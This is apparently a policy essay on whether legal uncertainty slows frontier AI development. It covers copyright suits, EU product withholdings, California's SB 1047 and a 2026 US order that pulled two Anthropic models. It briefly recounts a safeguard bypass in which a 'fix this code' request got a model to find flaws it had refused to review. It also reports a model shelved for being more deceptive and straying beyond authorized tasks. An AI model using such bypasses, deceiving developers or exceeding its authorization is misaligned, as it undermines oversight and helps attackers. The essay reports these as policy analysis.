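Copyright damages depend on the number of works a company infringed, not on how many models it trained on them or how large the models were. Once a company had copied a million books, training a model ten times larger on the same books added little to what it could owe. A threat can slow the next model only if building that model increases the penalty, and copyright law mostly did not do this. A government threat to bar the next model's release would be different, because the company would not yet have lost what was being threatened. The copyright cases are therefore weaker evidence against the proposal than they first appear.

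In its complaint, the *Times* asked for a remedy closer to a ban, a court order to destroy the models that OpenAI had trained on the newspaper's articles. OpenAI kept building new models anyway, perhaps because judges rarely order anything so drastic when money would compensate the copyright owner.

Ross, by contrast, closed its search engine in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). This was four years before any judge ruled on its fair use defense, so Ross was driven out by the expense of litigation rather than by a ruling, much as legal bills drove away the implant suppliers. Its experience also fits the theory that legal threats affect small companies more than large ones.

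### What the lawsuits did change

The suits seem to have changed where developers got their data. OpenAI signed licensing deals with the Associated Press in July 2023, the German publisher Axel Springer that December, and News Corp in May 2024. News reports valued the News Corp deal at more than $250 million over five years. Some of these deals also let ChatGPT show current news in its answers, so OpenAI might have wanted them even if training without a license had clearly been legal.

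The court records in Anthropic's case give more direct evidence. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, but its staff became less keen to train on them, partly for legal reasons. The company then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup ruled that this was lawful. Anthropic had become more careful about the law, but it was training on at least as many books as before.

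Meta's managers, by contrast, discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, then gave up and took books from a pirate library. An engineering director there had warned colleagues that licensing even one book would undermine the company's fair use defense. The warning had some basis, because a judge who sees that owners are already selling licenses may conclude that unlicensed copying harms their market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, makes this argument against OpenAI, telling Stein that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist." Uncertainty therefore gave developers a reason to buy licenses, in case they lost in court, but also a reason not to, since buying them could make losing more likely.

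Developers also became more secretive. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, published in February 2023, listed the training data, including a collection of pirated books called Books3. Writers who sued Meta that July used the paper as evidence. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published later that month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already refused to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Still, a developer that fears lawsuits has a strong motive to write down and publish less. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to slow AI on safety grounds, because officials and outside researchers need to know what companies are building. The European Union has since required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, as Kochetkov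 notes.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office in 2023 that the cost of "actual or potential" copyright liability would kill or significantly hamper AI development. Developers then faced potential liability for three years, and one of them paid $1.5 billion, but the models still improved enormously. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, an industry group whose members include large technology companies, now warns that a loss for OpenAI "could affect, delay, or restrict the development of AI tools and models." That may prove true, since a clear ruling against training would restrict developers much more than an open question does. But CCIA has an interest in the outcome, and the similar warning in 2023 was wrong.

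### Products that Meta and Apple withheld from Europe

In Europe, legal uncertainty kept AI products off the market. In June 2024 Apple said it would not offer Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, to iPhone users in the European Union that year. It blamed "regulatory uncertainties" about the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to make some of their products work with competitors' products. The same month, Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after complaints from privacy campaigners and a request from the Irish data protection regulator. In July Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

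| What the company withheld | Available elsewhere, or planned | Available in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring (using a phone from a Mac) | September 2024 | Still unavailable a year later |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Meta's training on Europeans' posts | June 2024 | May 2025 |
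| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | No license for companies based there |

Both companies had other reasons to emphasize how unclear the rules were. Withholding a popular product puts pressure on officials. Apple was also fighting the Digital Markets Act, and Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the company's announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors. Meta organized an open letter in September 2024 asking European regulators for quicker and clearer decisions.

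But there is good evidence that the law mattered to Apple. Mac users in the European Union could use Apple Intelligence in 2024, because the act's duties covered the iPhone and not the Mac. Apple was offering much the same product in the same countries, and only the legal position differed. This does not show whether Apple feared an unclear rule or just disliked a strict one. A clear duty to open the features to competitors might have delayed them even longer.

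Meta's delay looks more like a response to uncertainty. The legal question was whether a company could train on people's posts without first asking them. In December 2024 the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities said companies could, under certain conditions. Meta launched its assistant three months later and began training on posts two months after that. Meta held off while it expected an answer and went ahead soon after it got one, as the theory of the option to wait predicts.

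Neither Meta nor Apple slowed its development outside the European Union. Meta released Llama 3.1 within a week of saying it would hold back its multimodal models from the EU. It still trained those models and offered them elsewhere, and did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. Its capital spending, mostly on data centers and servers, rose from about $28 billion in 2023 to $39 billion in 2024. Apple postponed a more capable version of its Siri assistant in March 2025, but the delay was worldwide, and Apple said the work was taking longer than expected.

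*To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh's review of abandoned AI projects, uses the term "regulatory flight" for companies that avoid developing technology in places with strict rules. Meta mainly withheld sales from Europe rather than development, since it could pay for a model with revenue from the rest of the world. American officials would have more power over American developers, who have their data centers, staff and headquarters in the country and could hardly give up their home market. The European case therefore probably understates how much a similar threat from Washington would affect releases. But it offers no evidence that uncertainty about releasing a model deters companies from training it.

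European governments also became less willing to keep up the pressure on AI companies. In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described how the European Union had scrapped a planned law on AI liability and was being pushed to soften others. The institute attributed this mainly to elections, security worries and the new American administration. Companies that waited saw the rules become more favorable to them. An American company that expected the same would have a reason to wait out a period of uncertainty and keep its models ready for release.

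### California's "reasonable care" dispute

In 2024 California nearly adopted a vague legal duty aimed directly at frontier models. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

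Opponents said that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a new technology. A carmaker accused of negligence can point to decades of engineering practice, but frontier developers had hardly any settled practice. A developer might learn what the law required only after a disaster, when a jury decided that it had done too little.

Wiener replied that reasonable care was one of the most familiar standards in American law and that people could already sue developers for failing to take it. He had adopted the phrase in August 2024 to meet industry complaints about stricter wording. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practice and government guidance, which would have made the duty clearer as these developed. Both sides had a point, because the standard was familiar but an engineer could not tell from it how many tests to run before releasing a model.

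Developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and one of its executives warned that it might slow progress. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, supported the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about its effect on California's innovation economy. The AI Now Institute, which quotes their letter, also notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Congress that regulation of AI was essential, only fifteen months before the company's lobbying.

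Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the vagueness of "reasonable care."

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law contains no general duty of reasonable care, so a developer can check fairly easily whether it has complied.

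Because of the veto, nobody can test the prediction that SB 1047 would have driven AI companies out of California or slowed them down. The months before the veto provide only a weak test. From February to September 2024, developers did not know whether the bill would soon impose a new duty on them, but they knew roughly when they would find out. According to the theory, uncertainty should cause the most delay in this situation. But Meta released Llama 3.1 in July, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two weeks before the veto. The likely reason the bill did not delay them is that it would mostly have penalized developers for catastrophes, which they did not expect to cause.

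The veto didn't make the law clearer either. Someone injured by an AI model could still sue its developer for failing to take reasonable care, as Wiener had said. Companies that had called this standard unworkable in the bill kept investing billions of dollars while it applied to them under existing law.

### Why organizations abandon AI projects

The best-known developers may not be typical. Chappidi and Singh studied a much wider range of organizations, including government agencies, universities and start-ups. They searched a public database of more than 2,000 AI controversies and found 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned an AI system. In their survey, people who build AI described 12 abandoned projects and 5 others that they thought their organizations should have abandoned.

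| Reason for abandoning the system | Database cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Complaints or resistance from the public, users or staff | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical and data problems | 23 | 14 |
| Changing priorities or weak support from managers | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time, expertise or computing power | 4 | 9 |

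Legal concerns came third in the database and last in the survey, though most cases had more than one cause. The database depends on news coverage, and organizations had put 85 percent of its abandoned systems into use before dropping them. The survey is more relevant to development because it includes many projects that never reached that stage, but only 28 people gave usable answers.

Legal concerns are also much broader than legal uncertainty. In the database, they often involved data protection or discrimination law, and an organization may drop a system because it clearly breaks such a law. The survey's detailed answers mention legal concerns in two projects, although the summary table shows one. Only one of the two projects involved a lack of regulatory guidance. That project, an AI tool to support software engineers, also had problems in all five other categories, so clearer guidance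 would probably not have saved it.

Chappidi and Singh also found that organizations often revive the systems they abandon. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later resumed operations in Pittsburgh. The hiring company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Meta similarly withheld its vision models from Europe but offered them elsewhere.

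The project in the survey closest to frontier development was an attempt to build a large language model in-house to compete with commercial ones. The organization gave up after testing the model, citing cost, a shortage of computing power, disappointing performance and a lack of customer interest. It did not cite legal concerns.

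## The 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the unpublished review system

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market three days after their release. Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule what officials would object to, and other developers then had reason to wonder whether they could sell their own next models. This is the closest thing yet to a test of legal uncertainty on frontier developers. But officials said they acted for security reasons and wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. The aftermath is therefore evidence of how these companies respond to legal uncertainty, but only indirect evidence of what happens when a government creates it on purpose to slow them down.

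### A review that companies could decline

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release and let only a handful of organizations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models before release.

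The draft gave the government 90 days for the tests, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. President Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives but canceled the event. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead," PBS reported. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. On June 2 he signed a milder version that allowed up to 30 days.

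Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer can voluntarily ask whether a model it is still building will count. It can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner sees the model, and to help select those partners. Because the test is classified, a company cannot tell on its own whether a model is covered, but it can find out by asking before it has spent its full development budget.

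The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later section leaves federal agencies' existing legal powers untouched. But a company could easily take the disclaimer as a promise that it would not need permission to release a model. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control system against Anthropic.

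### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners who defend computer systems. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the release can't have surprised officials.

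At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license for the two models themselves, according to a Harvard Law Review essay on whether the department had the power to do this. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use them, including people in the United States and its own employees. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export wherever the person is, which lawyers call a deemed export.

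Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its users, so by midnight it had shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials had wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. This inference is reasonable, since the department must have known that AI companies don't ask customers for passports.

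### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026) describes the method in *‘Fix this code’*. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

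Sacks gave the administration's version in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length and took to be the official story. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He said officials then imposed the control "reluctantly" and hoped to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He added that Anthropic could hardly call a flaw in Fable's safeguards minor when it had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon.

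Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It also said probably no developer could yet make a model that resists every such technique. In its two public accounts, the company did not mention a request that Amodei had turned down.

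Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the problem was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Amazon researchers obtained one demonstration of an actual exploit, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same one, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, concluded that the researchers had used Fable for ordinary defensive work. Neither Anthropic nor the reviewer it chose was neutral, but the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, which is hard to explain if the technique itself was the danger. Outsiders have little more than one side's word on whether Amodei refused a reasonable request.

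Officials also gave reasons that don't fit Sacks's account well. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its computer systems. Another source complained that Anthropic had brought in Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat." Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court. In February, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

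Anthropic therefore could not be sure what would end the ban. It might have to block one technique, prevent every similar technique, wait for the government to secure its computers, or repair a political relationship. Mowshowitz pointed out that blocking one technique would be easy but preventing all of them was impossible. The legal uncertainty was severe, though there is no good evidence that anyone created it as a deterrent.

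### The ban ends and OpenAI holds back

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security." On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

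In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, among other things, according to DW's summary of Lutnick's letter. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to joint testing, and quickly report serious ways to bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic did this even though it thought the technique gave attackers no special advantage. This is a clear case of over-deterrence, pushing people to be more cautious than the law requires or to give up lawful and useful activity. However, Anthropic only made Fable less useful to programmers and did not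 give up building a successor.

The government held up OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, after two White House offices had raised concerns. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

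*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) objects to making this kind of access process "the long-term default" but says that going along with it was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI had certainly taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is very plausible, because OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its best product overnight and would not have needed an explicit threat.

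However, OpenAI had already finished the model and paid for its training when the request came, so it gave up about two weeks of general sales. To affect training in the same way, officials would have to make a company doubt that a model it had not yet built would ever reach customers, and a clearance after twelve days is more likely to reassure the company.

Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, thought the government was running a licensing regime while officially denying it, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went. Kahn also mentioned a report that the government was working with the leading developers on explicit voluntary standards. A developer that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object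 to a release, at least over cybersecurity.

### A rulebook for the companies in the room

Executive Order 14409 had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 3 the White House said that it had finished the framework on time, but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the final document, so even those companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

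People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security, but it defines neither phrase clearly. It leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

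The limit on employees is the only reported part of the framework that affects internal use, so it could in principle slow research. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and by then a developer may have used the model internally for months. Another month of restricted access would probably slow its research only a little. The developer could also plan for the delay, because it would know the cost in advance. In the earlier example, in which waiting costs a developer $200 million a month, a 30-day review would cost $200 million.

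Developers outside the meetings knew much less. Smaller AI companies complained about this to Nolan (2026), and critics warned that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the document, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Tech Policy Press suggested a compromise: officials would keep the tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

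Unpublished rules are a poor way to slow frontier development, because the companies that build the most capable models are the ones that saw the rules. The exemption for open-weight models makes matters worse, because a developer can avoid review by publishing a model's parameters, after which nobody can withdraw the model or repair its safeguards. Few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars to escape a month's delay, but a smaller developer that already leans toward open release might find the exemption attractive.

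The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 13, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The largest developers kept releasing models in November.

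### What people expected in June

Two days after the order, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned that companies would deliberately delay new models. They wrote that the government "should not hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head," as quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Their prediction matters most here because legal uncertainty can slow AI only if companies respond to it this way.

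Anthropic went further and wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." Nobody can check this prediction, because the government never did so. It left GPT-5.5 on the market, and within three weeks it had accepted an imperfect repair to Fable.

About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized it. According to SC Media, the signers argued that models like Mythos were quite good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good," and that the Amazon technique only allowed secure code review, which other models could also do. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. The ban ended so soon that any such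 harm would be very hard to detect. But the argument counts against the proposal, because a longer ban would keep a model from the people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI had a different concern, that a ban would shrink a safety-minded company's lead over its rivals. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* points out that this lead might be only a few months. The post cites estimates that 30 to 70 percent of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Anthropic could fall back on its older Opus 4.8, but those employees would lose the better model for their research.

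By a rough calculation, Anthropic probably lost little work. If half of its staff lost access to Fable for 18 days, and people get 20 percent more done with Fable than with Opus 4.8, then each affected employee lost about 17 percent of their normal output over that period, and the company as a whole lost about a day and a half of work. The true loss was probably larger, because foreign employees also could not work on the two models, and the company's leaders presumably spent most of those weeks dealing with the order. Even so, the loss was small compared with a lead measured in months.

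Dean Ball remarked that the June order's rule on foreign employees was plausibly, if accidentally, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement," meaning the use of AI to build better AI. If the rule had been permanent, it could have slowed development directly, because a developer's research would suffer badly if half of its researchers could never use its best model. No other part of the order could have done this, and the rule did not depend on vagueness, since Anthropic knew exactly which employees it had to exclude.

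Few people could predict how long the ban would last. About six days before Fable came back for customers everywhere on July 1, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave only a 30 percent chance that American customers would have it by that date. Developers who had feared an open-ended ban learned that the government would settle within three weeks, so the same threat would probably frighten them less next time.

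### The releases that followed

If Chilson and Thierer were right, the gaps between model releases should have grown after June. The table covers the flagship models of the two companies whose releases the government delayed. For November releases, it gives the gap as a range, calculated from the first and last days of the month.

| Model | Released | Weeks since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|
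| *Anthropic* | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected organizations) | April 2026 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 9 to 13 |
| *OpenAI* | | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 |
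| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 (limited at first) | June 26, 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 18 to 22 |

Anthropic's average gap between releases rose from a little over 9 weeks before the order to between 10 and 12 weeks after it. Most of the increase that is certain comes from the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was off the market for nearly three of those weeks. It returned on July 1, and Fable 5.1 came out 9 weeks later, which matches the previous gap. Anthropic may have wanted to give Fable 5 its full time on sale, or the dispute may have occupied the staff who would have prepared the next release. Either reason would explain a delay of a few weeks but wouldn't suggest that Anthropic had become reluctant to build models.

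OpenAI's long gap is misleading because in those months the company also built GPT-6 Astra and another model that it decided not to release. It moved on to a new generation of models while the review framework was secret.

Anthropic also did not withhold its best work from customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5.1 as generally available, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners, the same division as in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company lowered its developer prices with that model, from $10 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and from $50 to $40 per million tokens the model writes. A company that expected to lose its product again at any moment might have charged more while it could, though competition and cheaper computing are enough to explain the cut.

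Release dates reflect decisions about training only after a delay. OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6 before it received the government's request, and Anthropic may well have begun work on Fable 5.1 before June 12. The November models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, are better evidence, but their version numbers suggest that they are improvements to existing models. A company may approve such improvements more readily than a new and much more expensive training run. If the June order led a board to cancel a run that would have produced a model in mid-2027, nobody outside the company would know yet.

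The available evidence on investment and internal use supports the same conclusion as the releases. In early July, just after the ban ended, Kahn reported an estimate that Meta would spend $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, nearly four times its total capital spending in 2024. Meta must have planned much of this before June, so the figure mainly shows that the order did not cause a sudden cut in investment. As for internal use, the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for sale, so a review before release would not have applied to it.

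Companies did change how they dealt with the government. Anthropic increased its commitment to joint testing, and OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company, which Altman presented as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. Kahn thought it was no coincidence that such a deal could also improve the company's relations with the administration. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill has a strong reason to spend money on keeping it, just as Coinbase spent heavily on politics while the SEC was suing it. Spending to keep goodwill is cheaper than giving up a model and lets development continue.

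### Delays that companies chose

Companies also held models back for reasons of their own, and some of these delays were longer than the government's.

| What happened | How long it lasted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public | 9 weeks, from April to June | Anthropic |
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 | 18 days in June | The government, by order |
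| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners | At least 12 days, from June 26 | The government, by request |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November | OpenAI |

The last case does not seem to have been slow-walking, although the dates alone would suggest it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's own standards. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the shortfall was in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. The federal review concentrates on cyberattacks, so a developer worried mainly about passing it would have had little reason to shelve a model for these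 faults.

Government pressure may still have played some part. After the events of June, a developer might set stricter standards for itself to avoid giving officials an excuse to intervene. The Hugging Face break-in also gave OpenAI good reason to be careful with a model that went beyond its instructions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't tell how much of that strictness came from fear of the government, from fear of lawsuits, and from test results.

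If the company's explanation is right, though, a specific test result delayed GPT-6.1 Astra longer than the vague federal threat delayed GPT-5.6. OpenAI's engineers also knew what they had to improve, and had a replacement on sale within about two months of the decision.

### What the release dates can't settle

To measure the effect of the June order, researchers would need to know how fast the same companies would have moved without it. The old pace might not have continued. AI systems were doing more of the work of building new ones, so the gaps might have shrunk to six or seven weeks, which would make Anthropic's 12 weeks a considerable slowdown. But larger models may take longer to train and test, so the gaps might have grown even without the order.

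There is also no obvious comparison group. Every American developer saw what happened to Anthropic and could imagine being targeted next. Chinese developers did not face the same threat, but they differ from American ones in their access to chips, their customers and their government's demands.

The framework exempts open-weight models, which allows a partial test of whether review slows developers. If it does, American companies that sell closed models should have lost ground since August to those that publish theirs. But the closed developers are richer and further ahead, and a company can switch groups to avoid the review. The export-control threat may also affect both groups, since an official who could restrict Fable on a Friday evening might try the same with an open-weight model before its release.

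There are also too few releases to reveal a small effect. Before the order, the gaps in the table ranged from 7 to 12 weeks. If a legal threat added two weeks to every gap, the effect would be indistinguishable from that variation, and detecting it with any confidence would take several more years of releases at this pace. If the threat had stopped development or doubled the time between models, the effect would already be visible in Anthropic's releases.

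Companies also faced a weaker threat than the one in the proposal. The government lifted its ban after 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 after 12, and the president had canceled an earlier version of the review because he thought it might hinder the industry. Boards therefore had good reason to expect that officials would eventually approve their next model. A government that openly wanted fewer frontier models, and kept one off the market for a year without explaining why, might frighten boards far more, but no American government has tried this.

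## Effects on American competitiveness

People who oppose slowing American AI companies usually point to China. Applied to deliberate legal uncertainty, their argument is that American companies would hesitate to build new models because they could not tell what the government would allow, while Chinese companies would carry on. Foreign customers would switch to suppliers that Washington could not shut off, and researchers would leave for countries where they could work undisturbed. The United States would then lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how safe the world's AI is.

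The argument's first step is its weakest, because American developers hardly slowed down after the June 2026 order. If a threat doesn't slow them, it can't make the country lose its lead in this way, but it doesn't slow AI either. Customers may still leave, since they care about losing a product they rely on, not about whether its developer is training the next one. The country could therefore suffer some of the harm of a slowdown without slowing AI.

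### How far behind the Chinese models are

The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can test them. Researchers usually measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which customers can reach only through their developers. They take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight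 model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, had found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

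Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warned that some scores come from only a few tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

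| Ability tested | Chinese model | Closed model that it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Combined cybersecurity score (Mantell and Stewart, October) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
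| Attacks on newer simulated networks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Raschka and Epoch AI count back from the day of the comparison, while AISI counts the time between the two models' releases, which gives a shorter gap.

A small gap in months can also hide a large difference in ability. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out in July. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent on a British and American test of hacking skills, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

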